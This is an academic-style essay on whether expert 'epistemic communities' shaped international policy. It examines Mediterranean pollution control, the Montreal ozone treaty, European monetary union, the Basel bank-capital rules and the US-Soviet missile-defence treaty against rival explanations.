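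Governments went ahead anyway, and in 1997 they adopted a programme that finally set deadlines under the land-based protocol, such as halving discharges of mercury, cadmium and lead by 2005 and ending them as far as possible by 2025. By 2005 every country had drawn up a national action plan. Each plan needed a baseline of current emissions, but most countries lacked measurements, so officials usually estimated it from standard figures for each type of source. Frantzi and Lovett took this as a sign that the institution could make decisions without its own monitoring data.

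The last method was interviews with 25 scientists and administrators. They agreed that the data were inadequate, and some said that countries' reporting depended more on willingness than on capacity. One scientist said that "the gap between scientifically correct and politically acceptable is huge". The scientists also complained that the Mediterranean had no permanent scientific advisory board like those of the Baltic and North-East Atlantic conventions.

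Frantzi and Lovett concluded that Haas's theory probably explains how the regime formed, but not how it later operated. Kütting had reached a similar view of MED POL, writing that its findings "are not acted on". She added that the parties had taken most of their science-based rules from elsewhere. The land-based protocol's lists of substances, for example, followed European Community law and the rules for the North-East Atlantic. The Mediterranean ecologists may well have agreed with those lists, but they did not need their own research programme to produce them.

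Both halves of Frantzi and Lovett's conclusion need some qualification. They tested how the regime later operated but relied largely on Haas for how it formed, where his evidence is weakest. Their test was whether monitoring results shaped decisions, which is a narrower question than whether experts did. Haas's mechanism depends on the beliefs of people in office. An ecologist in a ministry could write a national action plan from long-held convictions without consulting the MED POL database. To rule that out, someone would have to find out who wrote the plans and what they believed.

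There is other evidence of decline, however, and some of it uses Haas's own standard. Frantzi's *What determines the institutional performance of environmental regimes?* (2008) looked only at how well the institution worked and found that the regime succeeded at first but was performing inadequately by the time she wrote. Costa dates the loss of momentum to the early 1990s. From then on, it was hard to get enough ratifications for new, stricter protocols to take effect. The revised Convention of 1995 did not come into force until 2004.

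The European Union meanwhile took up environmental protection in the Mediterranean, which makes later changes in policy harder to credit to the original network of scientists. Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer, who reassessed Mediterranean cooperation forty years after its launch, regard the environment as a priority of EU foreign policy in the region since the 1990s, but Costa thinks it remained marginal. The budget supports Costa's view. In 2005 the EU and its Mediterranean partners set out to clean up the sea by 2020, but for 2007 to 2010 the EU earmarked only €33 million for the effort, 9 per cent of its regional funds for its Mediterranean neighbours.

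Costa's account of how this cooperation works challenges Haas's argument most. Environment officials in the EU and neighbouring countries still formed alliances, shared money and technical knowledge, and used international rules to strengthen their position at home, much as their predecessors had in the 1970s. But their influence rarely extended beyond small circles of officials to the people who could change policy. If Costa is right, a transnational network of officials can survive after losing its influence. Haas could reply that many of these officials sat in coordinative bodies, or that they no longer shared the ecologists' beliefs, but he would need evidence about the later officials.

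The latest official assessment is the 2023 Mediterranean Quality Status Report, which the Convention's parties addressed in a decision titled *The 2023 Mediterranean Quality Status Report and a Renewed Ecosystem Approach Policy*. According to UNEP, the report uses quality-checked data, mainly from national sources, to assess whether the sea and coast meet a standard called Good Environmental Status. This assessment is closer to Kütting's test than to a count of new laws. It cannot settle the argument over the early decades, because the old monitoring data are not a reliable baseline. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–8 December 2023* (2023) records that land-based pollution was still a main item when the parties met, 43 years after they signed the protocol against it.

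The Mediterranean evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Haas made. In a few countries, most clearly Algeria, policy moved towards the scientists' advice after they had gained data and standing, and neither French pressure nor an earlier change of mind explains this well. The Italian case gives some reason to think that a place in government gave experts more influence than expertise alone. The evidence does not show that the experts made the sea cleaner, and it counts against the expectation that their influence would last as long as the institutions they helped to build.

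## How did experts inside the US government shape the ozone treaty?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a harder test of Haas's theory than the Mediterranean case. The chemicals were profitable, the companies that made them had their own scientists, and several members of Ronald Reagan's cabinet opposed new controls. Haas's account, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), draws on UNEP and State Department files and on more than thirty-five interviews he conducted between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters.

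His main claim was that an epistemic community won over the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, and so changed the choices facing every other government and company. The US government has since released many of the papers in which its agencies argued over the treaty, so readers can now check much of what he said about Washington.

### The science

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere. Radiation there splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Ozone screens out ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In May 1985 Joseph Farman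 and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted such a loss. Some scientists suspected that the weather, rather than chlorine, had caused it. An expedition settled the question, but it announced firm results only after governments had signed the treaty.

### Who held which posts

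UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people whom Haas counted as members. Many were scientists in universities and research institutes, such as Rowland, Molina, Farman and the meteorologist Paul Crutzen. The others held posts from which they could affect policy directly:

| Organisation | People Haas names | What the post allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Lee Thomas, its administrator, and officials in two of its offices | Regulating CFCs at home |
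| State Department | John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, in the bureau for oceans, environment and science | Drafting the US position and leading the delegation |
| NASA | Robert Watson and Richard Stolarski | Funding research and assessing the science |
| UNEP | Mostafa Tolba, its executive director, and Peter Usher | Bringing governments together and proposing compromises |

The EPA had unusually wide regulatory powers. A 1977 law let its administrator restrict any substance that he reasonably expected to damage the stratosphere and endanger health, without having to prove the damage. The agency banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. NASA could not regulate, but it controlled about 70 per cent of federal spending on ozone research, according to *NASA and the Environment* (Lambright, 2005). Congress had also ordered it to report on the science every two years.

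Watson fits Haas's definition well. He was a British-born chemist who wrote his doctoral thesis on chlorine chemistry, and he already considered ozone loss a real threat when he took charge of NASA's upper-atmosphere research in 1980. Yet in 1984 he sided with industry in asking for more research before any further ban. He shared the other scientists' causal beliefs for some years before he supported their policy.

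Thomas, Negroponte and Benedick are more doubtful members, because none of them was an atmospheric scientist. Haas described the community as scientists and "concerned policymakers", which makes it easier to show that the community had power. But if officials become members once scientists have convinced them, their support for controls is part of what the theory has to explain. It is clearer to treat the scientists as the community and these three as officials who took up its advice. Thomas also made his own judgement about acceptable risk, which chemistry alone could not have settled. Lambright reports that he regarded any extra exposure to ultraviolet radiation as bad and concluded that the EPA had to seek the fullest possible ban.

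### From a shared assessment to a US position

Before 1980 several countries published their own assessments of the ozone layer. Watson thought that policymakers spent too much time on the differences between these reports, even when the reports broadly agreed, so he set out to replace them with a single document. By 1984 his partners included the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP, a West German ministry and the Commission of the European Communities. About 150 scientists contributed to the resulting report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which ran to three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages. A NASA report of January 1986 gave model projections of a global ozone loss of 5 to 8 per cent by the end of the twenty-first century, and up to 14 per cent near the poles.

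Watson invited some scientists who had little to contribute, hoping they would raise interest in their own countries, much as UNEP had done in the Mediterranean. He also wanted to stop governments from dismissing the findings as American research, and he largely succeeded. The European governments kept resisting deep cuts, but they had to argue from an assessment that their own Commission had sponsored.

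Industry acted next, in September 1986, when the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, attributes this to the growing scientific consensus. He was the chief US negotiator, so he knew the events well but also had a stake in how people remembered them.

On 28 November 1986 Allen Wallis, an under secretary of state, approved the US delegation's objectives. The United States would seek an early freeze on emissions, then scheduled cuts until only uses with no substitute remained, with regular reviews of the science. Opponents understood this as a cut of 95 per cent. Only some of the other agencies had agreed to the objectives, and only at staff level.

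This comes close to bureaucratic preemption, because a small group of officials had committed the United States to phasing out a major industrial product before the cabinet had discussed it. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow, reasonably asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified such a policy. The officials had been able to act because few people senior to them paid attention until a treaty began to look likely.

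### The fight in Reagan's cabinet

By the spring of 1987, officials in the Interior and Commerce departments, the budget office and the White House science office were trying to weaken the US position. In April, Negroponte warned Wallis in *Action Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Oceans* that lower-level officials at several agencies wanted to accept the European Community's offer of a 20 per cent cut and give up on anything deeper. Interior also questioned the science and had a reasonable complaint about fairness, because the Europeans and Japanese had not followed the near-total American ban on CFC spray cans.

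Negroponte's memo gave Wallis talking points to use with the heads of these agencies, and they contained almost no atmospheric chemistry. The main argument was that if the United States obstructed a treaty, the courts and Congress would impose controls on American companies alone. A court had already ordered the EPA to propose a decision on domestic rules, and two senators were holding back bills for extreme cuts only as long as the talks made progress. The EPA's legal duty to act gave the treaty's supporters an argument that was unavailable to a coordinative body and that worked even on officials who doubted the science.

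The dispute went to the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese. The council first met on the subject on 20 May but did not resolve it. That month Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers completed a cost-benefit study, which the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) first published. The economists estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. They estimated that a further cut of 30 per cent would save another 78,700 lives.

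The economists were valuable allies because they had no history of supporting the treaty. In *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), its talking points for a meeting with the president, the Council of Economic Advisers recalled its initial scepticism and compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. But the Council's study relied on EPA estimates of cancer deaths up to the year 2165. The EPA's experts therefore influenced the cabinet indirectly, by providing the figures from which more trusted advisers drew their conclusions. Most of the benefit was not in dispute, since nearly 93 per cent of the lives saved came from the freeze and the first cut, and the fiercest argument was over the second cut.

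Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, who led the opposition, then damaged his own case in late May, when newspapers quoted him as suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and suntan lotion. Environmentalists came to press conferences wearing all three.

On 18 June the Domestic Policy Council sent Reagan a memo that set out his options and listed which agencies supported each. All the agencies supported a freeze at 1986 levels. The table gives the main disagreements.

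| Question | State Department and EPA | Main alternatives | Reagan's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cut, of 20% | Automatic unless two-thirds of the parties reverse it; five other agencies fully agreed | Only if a majority of the parties votes for it (Interior); none scheduled (White House science office) | Automatic |
| Second cut, of 30% | Automatic unless two-thirds of the parties reverse it; no other agency agreed | Only if a majority of the parties votes for it (six agencies); none scheduled (Interior, Commerce, White House science office) | Automatic |
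| Credit for the 1978 ban on spray cans | Do not ask for it | Ask for it (Interior and the White House science and environment offices) | Do not ask |

The White House science office, which advised the president, took the most cautious position on both cuts. Its head, William Graham, wanted no regulation until scientists had resolved more of the uncertainties. Officials in scientific posts therefore did not all favor the same policy. This supports Haas's view that experts' shared beliefs determine how they use their positions, but it shows that there was less consensus on the science than his theory requires.

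Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive calls what happened in between something of a mystery. Benedick credited Secretary of State George Shultz, who had warned Meese that the United States would lose its credibility abroad if it reversed its position. The economists' study probably also helped. The Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the conservatives in the administration, and Reagan had skin cancer surgery in 1985 and 1987. Thomas later told TIME that Reagan was especially supportive when it became clear that business backed the treaty and alternatives to CFCs had a market.

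No atmospheric scientist persuades the president in any of these explanations. Haas's theory accounts well for the origin of the ambitious position and for the estimates that helped defend it. The position survived because a powerful cabinet member took it up, and he seems to have cared at least as much about diplomacy as about ozone.

### What governments agreed in Montreal

Watson and Daniel Albritton, a government atmospheric scientist, advised the US delegation while organising the Antarctic expedition of August and September 1987. Lambright reports that they told negotiators what they knew and what they did not. At UNEP, Tolba pressed governments to compromise. In February the State Department had encouraged him to take an active role, and in May Negroponte (1987) credited him in *Ozone Protection Negotiations* with bringing an agreement within reach.

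Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and 24 countries signed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, the pact would cut CFC production to half its 1986 level by 1998 and freeze halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The agreed cut was well short of the 95 per cent that the United States had first proposed, but it matched the instructions Reagan had approved in June.

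The strongest evidence arrived after the treaty was signed. In October 1987 the expedition's leaders found that ozone over Antarctica fell where active chlorine rose, which pointed clearly to CFCs. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of about 100 scientists that Watson had organised, reported losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over parts of the Northern Hemisphere. By September Thomas was calling for a complete phase-out. The treaty made it easier to tighten controls because it required regular reviews and set up permanent expert panels to inform them. Haas expected epistemic communities to leave behind lasting institutions of this kind. Governments used the reviews to expand the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

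### Why Britain resisted

British scientists had discovered the Antarctic losses, but their government was among the firmest opponents of controls. As in Italy, having experts in the country was not enough. According to Benedick, the European Community based its position largely on data from a few companies, including Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France. Company executives often served on official delegations, and American negotiators once found an official Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick also accuses the British government of ending its funding for the Antarctic research in 1985 for political reasons. He negotiated against Britain, so his account of its motives calls for some caution.

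Some British scientists had also been wary. James Lovelock, who first detected CFCs in the atmosphere, thought Molina and Rowland were pressing for a ban with missionary zeal. He asked for a "bit of British caution", according to the New Statesman (2012). For nearly a decade, almost no US university chemistry department invited Rowland to speak. The scientists who raised the alarm in the 1970s did not yet represent a consensus in their profession.

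Britain had no equivalent of Watson's programme, which had a large budget and a legal duty to report to legislators. It did have the Stratospheric Ozone Review Group, which published reports in 1987 and 1988. According to court testimony from a later libel trial, in McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994), the group's executive secretary worked for the Department of the Environment, and its one member from a chemical company was only an observer. British officials could therefore hear the evidence from their own scientists without ICI deciding how to present it.

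Margaret Thatcher, a trained chemist, took up the issue publicly in autumn 1988. In early March 1989 the European Community agreed to phase out CFCs by the end of the century, and a few days later Britain hosted a conference of 123 countries, where 20 more promised to join the treaty. The order of events suggests that the review group persuaded the British government, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the Ozone Trends Panel's findings and DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs, which came in the same year as the group's second report.

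Britain signed the Montreal Protocol a year before Thatcher changed her position, accepting a 50 per cent cut while its government was still sceptical. This supports Haas's main claim better than a British change of mind in 1986 would have, because it suggests that the American position had altered Britain's options before British experts persuaded many people.

### Did the United States and DuPont bring the others along?

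In July 1987 the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union were still resisting large cuts in CFCs. Two months later a treaty that included large cuts was open for signature. The United States was the dominant producer, and its delegation was seeking restrictions on CFC-related imports from countries that stayed outside the treaty. Even a government that doubted the science therefore risked losing export markets if it refused to join.

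The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans on its own in 1978, and other governments responded with partial bans at most. More countries followed its lead in 1987, when that lead came with a treaty and a penalty for staying out. Experts helped direct American power towards the treaty, but their counterparts in a small country could not have produced the same result, however many posts they held.

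DuPont's decisions are harder to interpret. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in early March 1988 the company's chairman rejected a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, DuPont announced that it would end production once substitutes were available. Its commercial position seems unlikely to have changed in three weeks, so the panel's findings are the most likely reason for the timing. But the announcement came after the Montreal agreement, so it can help explain how governments later reached a full phase-out, but not why they first agreed to cut production by half.

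### The case for self-interest

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont's pursuit of profit shaped the treaty, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and the company had already identified promising alternatives. International rules would close the old market for every producer and create a new one in which DuPont and a few others could charge more. Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell had argued earlier that environmental rules in general are easier to adopt when the companies they regulate stand to gain from them.

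This explains why American industry accepted controls in 1986 and then stayed out of Hodel's campaign, something Haas's account leaves unclear. If Washington was going to regulate anyway, American companies were better off with a treaty that also bound ICI and Atochem. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that accounts centred on governments overlook the power companies had because they controlled the technology. Ministers who set a deadline still needed chemical companies to invent the substitutes.

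But two of the three causes that Maxwell and Briscoe name came from outside DuPont. Scientists discovered the ozone hole, and Congress, the courts and the EPA created the threat of domestic regulation. Without those two causes, DuPont would have had a declining product and expensive alternatives that few customers had reason to buy.

Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta applied a similar argument to states. They expected a government to push for strict rules if its people were highly vulnerable to the damage and the cost of preventing it was low, and to hold back if vulnerability was low and the cost was high. Their theory can explain why countries with very different scientific establishments took the same side. For example, Canada, Norway and New Zealand all supported the American position, and none had as large a CFC industry to protect as Britain or France.

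The theory explains US policy less well. Americans were about as vulnerable to skin cancer in 1987 as in 1981, when the new Reagan administration put the EPA's proposed CFC rules on hold. The cost of controls may have fallen as alternatives became more promising, but Reagan's cabinet still disagreed about the national interest in June 1987. Governments also could not directly observe their vulnerability to ozone loss. They had to rely on estimates like the EPA's projections of cancer deaths, so experts had already helped define the interests that the theory uses to explain policy.

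### Litfin's case for framing

In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin accepts that knowledge mattered but doubts that scientific consensus produced the treaty. Many scientists were reluctant to say what governments should do. Anyone could use their findings, and influence passed to "knowledge brokers", her term for people who interpret research for policymakers. According to *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, she holds that interpretation counted for more than scientific fact. The brokers, several of them at the EPA, presented the ozone problem in a way that favoured precaution, and governments acted before the science was settled.

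The timing supports her. Benedick himself stresses that when the talks took place, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss outside the polar regions, and the models gave varying and sometimes contradictory results. In its memo to Reagan, the Domestic Policy Council acknowledged that its members disagreed about the evidence but recommended strong action, partly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long. Once officials accepted this reasoning, uncertainty became a reason to act early, because they could not take back any CFCs released while they waited for proof.

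Litfin also explains why the same assessment could lead to such different policies. The Europeans proposed a cut of 20 per cent and the Americans one of 95 per cent, and no calculation in the three volumes of *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* required them to settle on 50. Haas could reply that the brokers were largely the same officials he counted as members of the epistemic community. The two theories overlap there, but they differ on why these officials had influence. Haas attributes it to agreed knowledge and the posts they held, and Litfin to their skill in presenting knowledge that was still open to dispute.

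She understates how much officials' posts mattered. According to *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), India Environment Portal's review of her book, she holds that the ability to persuade depends on the strength of competing ways of framing a problem, not on institutional position. But the State Department and the EPA won an automatic second cut even though they failed to persuade any other agency to support it. Their officials had written the original US position, the EPA faced a court order to act, and the secretary of state could insist that the president decide.

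## Does the same group need posts in every country?

An epistemic community doesn't need members in every government, as long as its ideas can cross borders in some other way. Haas wrote that once a community has influenced one state's decision makers, those decision makers may go on to influence what other states want and do. The theory also allows for communities with members in several countries. Scientists with similar beliefs worked for several Mediterranean governments at once, while the ambitious plan behind the ozone treaty came from a small group of officials in Washington.

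Like-minded experts may hold similar posts in many countries, as the central bankers who designed Europe's monetary union did. A powerful state may instead adopt a policy and leave others to adjust to it, which is roughly how governments came to share rules on bank capital. Experts in one country may also persuade their counterparts in a rival state, who then try to persuade their own leaders. The usual example is the treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences.

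### Parallel posts: central bankers and monetary union

In June 1988 the European Community's heads of government asked a committee to propose stages towards economic and monetary union. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, chaired the committee, and its other members were all twelve governors of the national central banks (Enderlein and Rubio, *25 years after the Delors Report*, 2014), a second commissioner and three outside experts. In April 1989 all seventeen signed a report that proposed a European system of central banks, which would aim at stable prices and take no instructions from governments. Most of this design went into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992.

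In *The role of the Delors Committee in the creation of EMU*, Verdun (1997) argued that earlier accounts paid too little attention to monetary experts. In the version she published in 1999, she concluded that the committee was an epistemic community.

The governors were an epistemic community for central banking, but hardly one for monetary union. They meet much of the definition. They valued stable prices, believed that politicians who control interest rates will sooner or later let inflation rise, and judged such claims by the same economics and statistics. They had also met regularly in Basel since 1964. A shared policy enterprise is harder to establish, because Karl Otto Pöhl of the German Bundesbank and Robin Leigh-Pemberton of the Bank of England both had doubts about monetary union, and the heads of government had set that goal before the committee met. The governors did agree on how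 to run a central bank, and so on what a union would need if politicians insisted on having one.

The experts had the most influence over the part of the plan that their own institutions would run. Governments accepted the central bank almost as the governors had designed it, but kept most economic policy for themselves, even though Delors's committee had warned that a common currency would also need some political integration and European steering of budgets and economic policy. *Jacques Delors and the relaunch of economic and monetary union*, a study based on some 250 interviews, explains the project through bargaining between governments, learning among the participants and Delors's skill as a broker. Enderlein and Rubio also think that many factors produced the union, and credit the committee with giving it technical legitimacy and political direction.

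Mitchell, in *Options for Europe*, accuses Delors of choosing the committee's members to avoid debate about national sovereignty and to push through a monetarist plan. The governors sat on the committee because of their jobs, so Delors could not pick them for their opinions, and two of them were sceptics. But Mitchell has a point about the absence of finance ministers, who would probably have given elected governments more control over the new bank.

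Similar posts carried very different powers. The Bundesbank had the legal power to set German interest rates, whereas the Treasury decided British rates until 1997. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England, signed the 1989 Delors Report on monetary union, but Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, opposed monetary union, and Britain later negotiated the right to stay out.

Parallel posts also don't help when the experts who hold them disagree. In Dunlop's study of growth hormones for cattle and a drug that raises milk yields, experts in the United States and the European Union interpreted the same evidence differently, and their governments used these interpretations to justify opposite policies. She also cites a survey of nuclear scientists in which political values and nationality affected the policies they preferred. A shared discipline is therefore not enough, although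 it can bring officials closer together unintentionally. *Understanding the epistemic sources of regulatory convergence* (2026), which looks at German financial policy since the 2008 crisis, argues that central banks with a strong research culture can spread common policies unwittingly.

### A leading state: the rules on bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. After Mexico ran out of money to pay its foreign debts in 1982, it became clear that several large banks had lent more to developing countries than their capital could cover. According to *Between power and purpose* (Kapstein, 1992), central bankers agreed that a run on one international bank could cause a global catastrophe, but they did not at first agree on what to do about it.

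Kapstein did not argue that the central bankers were an epistemic community, because they shared a view of the danger but had no common policy project. Haas therefore classed them as only "epistemic-like". Kapstein attributed the eventual agreement to the political power of the United States and Britain and to a purpose the two countries shared.

The American motive was partly commercial. In 1983 Congress told regulators to set minimum levels of capital and to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. American banks complained that Japanese competitors, which held less capital, could lend more cheaply. Stricter rules at home would widen that advantage unless other countries adopted them too.

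The Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from the main banking countries, had discussed capital for years without agreeing on a standard. The Americans and the British therefore negotiated separately. On 8 January 1987, after three months of talks, the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) announced a common measure. *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), a consultation paper published the same day, gave its principal objective as convergence among all countries with major banking centres. Other governments could see that their banks might have to meet the new standard, because those banks needed to operate in New York and London, where American and British supervisors could enforce it.

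By December the Basel Committee had a proposal of its own, which recorded "important minority views". The final accord of July 1988 required banks to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. Ordinary company loans counted in full, home mortgages at half their value, and loans to rich countries' governments usually at zero. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, but only $4 million for $100 million of mortgages. Japan won a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital.

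The IMF (1996) instead attributed the committee's success to its small, unchanging membership, whose supervisors had built working relationships and reached agreements through "mutual education and persuasion". It also thought the committee benefited from consulting the banks and leaving enforcement to national authorities. This may be a good description of how the committee normally worked, but unlike Kapstein's account, it does not explain why years of discussion led to a standard within twelve months of the American and British announcement.

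Power explains the later spread of the rules less well. Quillin reports that more than 100 countries had implemented the accord by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody made a systematic political effort to promote it. Regulators wanted to be seen enforcing it, and banks wanted to comply. Once the largest financial centres had a common standard, adopting it became a sign of respectability, and a government could do so without sharing any theory of why banks fail.

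A leading state must first reach agreement at home. Three federal agencies had to approve the American side of the 1987 proposal. *US foreign policy and the governance of finance* argues that this divided system keeps the United States from acting as a single lead negotiator, so that American regulators have to coordinate with one another as well as with foreigners. The ozone negotiators also struggled to reach agreement with Reagan's cabinet.

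### Persuading a rival: nuclear arms control

The United States had no such leverage over the Soviet Union, which did not depend on American markets and distrusted American motives. Yet in 1972 the two governments agreed to leave almost all their cities undefended against nuclear missiles. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traces the idea to an American epistemic community.

The American arms control community was made up of economists, physicists and strategists, many of them at Harvard, MIT or the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In the late 1950s they began to argue that the most likely cause of a nuclear war was fear of a surprise attack. If a country's missiles are easy to destroy, its leaders will feel pressure in a crisis to launch them before they lose them, and the other side knows this. If both countries can still retaliate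 after the worst possible attack, neither gains by striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling and his colleagues concluded that enemies had a common interest in protecting each other's ability to retaliate. They called efforts to do this arms control, to distinguish them from disarmament.

The same reasoning led many of them to oppose missile defence. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so it could make striking first more attractive. The other side would respond by building more missiles, which cost less than the interceptors needed to shoot them down. Both countries would spend a great deal and become less safe.

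This was hard for political leaders to accept, since it meant telling citizens that they were safer without protection. But nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two armed states. As Adler points out, leaders could form expectations about one only from theories and abstract models, which these experts had produced. This was an extreme case of the uncertainty that Haas thought gave experts a chance to influence policy. The lack of experience also meant that no evidence could easily prove the experts wrong.

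Members and allies of the community took office under President Kennedy in 1961. Jerome Wiesner of MIT became the president's science adviser. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, hired Charles Hitch, Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen from RAND, and John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor close to Schelling, also joined the Pentagon. Kennedy had campaigned on a supposed shortage of American missiles, not on limiting defences, so the experts did not get their jobs by promising a policy he had already chosen. Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, but its role was mainly to coordinate, whereas McNamara's analysts examined the weapons budget. For several years McNamara refused to deploy a national missile defence that the military wanted. In September 1967, under pressure from Congress and President Johnson, he announced a small system in a speech that otherwise explained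 why large ones were a mistake.

Soviet scientists heard the argument through the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together researchers from both sides since 1957. Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, shortly before he entered the White House. At a meeting in India in January 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence, and the Soviet participants were mostly sceptical. A smaller Soviet-American study group continued the discussion, and several Soviet scientists changed their minds over the next few years. They were senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and could take the argument to officials no American adviser could have reached.

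Soviet leaders took longer to accept the argument. When McNamara put it to Premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Soviet engineers were then building a missile defence system around Moscow. Formal talks began in November 1969, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 26 May 1972. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

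Soviet self-interest is another possible explanation, and it may well account for why the Soviet leaders signed when they did. The Moscow system worked poorly, and the US Senate had narrowly approved a larger American one in 1969. A government that expects to lose a race has good reason to call it off, whatever it believes about stability. Adler's account better explains what they signed, because a government that still thought of defence as Kosygin did in 1967 would have looked for a way to restrain the Americans and keep its own system growing. But to tell whether the leaders had learned a new view of defence or were calculating their interests, historians would need good evidence of what Brezhnev's circle believed, and the private conversations of Soviet scientists do not provide that evidence.

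The American experts were also less united than Haas's theory requires. Adler describes them as several factions with common opponents. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the founding books on arms control, and RAND's Albert Wohlstetter both came to support missile defence. By Haas's test, such a serious disagreement should have led the community to withhold its advice, but it kept advising, and its majority view became American policy. Cross argues that communities vary in strength and that researchers should study their internal workings to find out why. The arms controllers' case suggests that a community can survive a good deal of dissent if its members in office agree with one another.

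### Why an open government can be harder to change

Thomas Risse-Kappen's *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1994) compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany responded to Western ideas about security in the 1980s. He argues that political structure determines how easily such ideas get in and how much they change policy. In the United States, experts can approach Congress, the press and many agencies, but they must then build a winning coalition. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons got a resolution through the House of Representatives in 1983, but Reagan's weapons programmes continued. In the Soviet Union, almost nobody could gain a hearing without the consent of those at the top, but policy changed quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev was listening.

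Matthew Evangelista similarly concluded in *The Paradox of State Strength* (1995) that a closed, centralised state is harder for outside experts to enter but changes more once they persuade the right official. For example, Soviet negotiators had resisted intrusive inspection for decades, but in 1986 Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov arranged for American scientists to install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Velikhov, a physicist with many American contacts, wanted to show that outsiders could monitor a ban on testing.

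Evangelista also saw the reverse of this paradox. When the Soviet system collapsed, foreigners could meet Russian officials and legislators far more easily, but no single official could ensure that a policy went through. Russia and the United States signed the START II nuclear arms treaty in January 1993, but the Russian parliament did not ratify it until 2000. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of the scientists and strategists who promoted nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, likewise found that many of the joint programmes began well and later faltered.

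Counting posts can be a misleading way to measure influence, because one adviser whom a Soviet leader trusted could achieve more than dozens of experts spread across Washington. But the leader also chose the adviser. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending before he heard most of the arguments for it, and he promoted people who gave him reasons to do it. Risse-Kappen's comparison is therefore better at explaining why Soviet policy could change so fast than at showing that the experts set its direction.

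### What happens when one government changes

Parallel posts are enough when experts share their beliefs across borders, hold offices with real authority and work on a subject that leaders are content to leave to them. The last condition is the easiest to lose. Haas noted earlier research in which contacts between officials of different governments weakened as their subject became politically important. When one government turns against the policy, the others can usually continue. Europe's single currency began in 1999 with eleven members and without Britain, although it could not have begun without Germany. The damage depends on which country leaves and whether the agreement requires everyone's consent.

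Posts in one leading state are enough when other states need access to its market and can comply without accepting the experts' reasoning. The experts then don't have to win posts abroad, but their policy depends on politics in that one state. Adler and Haas concluded that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power on behalf of practices that experts helped to create. If the leading state loses interest, governments that complied under pressure have little reason to continue, unless the policy has become routine or they have come to believe in it. The capital rules had become routine in many countries and outlasted the original bargain. Cooperation between regulators was less durable. *The 'ebb and flow' of transatlantic regulatory cooperation in banking* finds that it grew from the late 1990s and declined after the 2008 financial crisis, when American and European regulators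 disagreed even over how to apply rules they had accepted.

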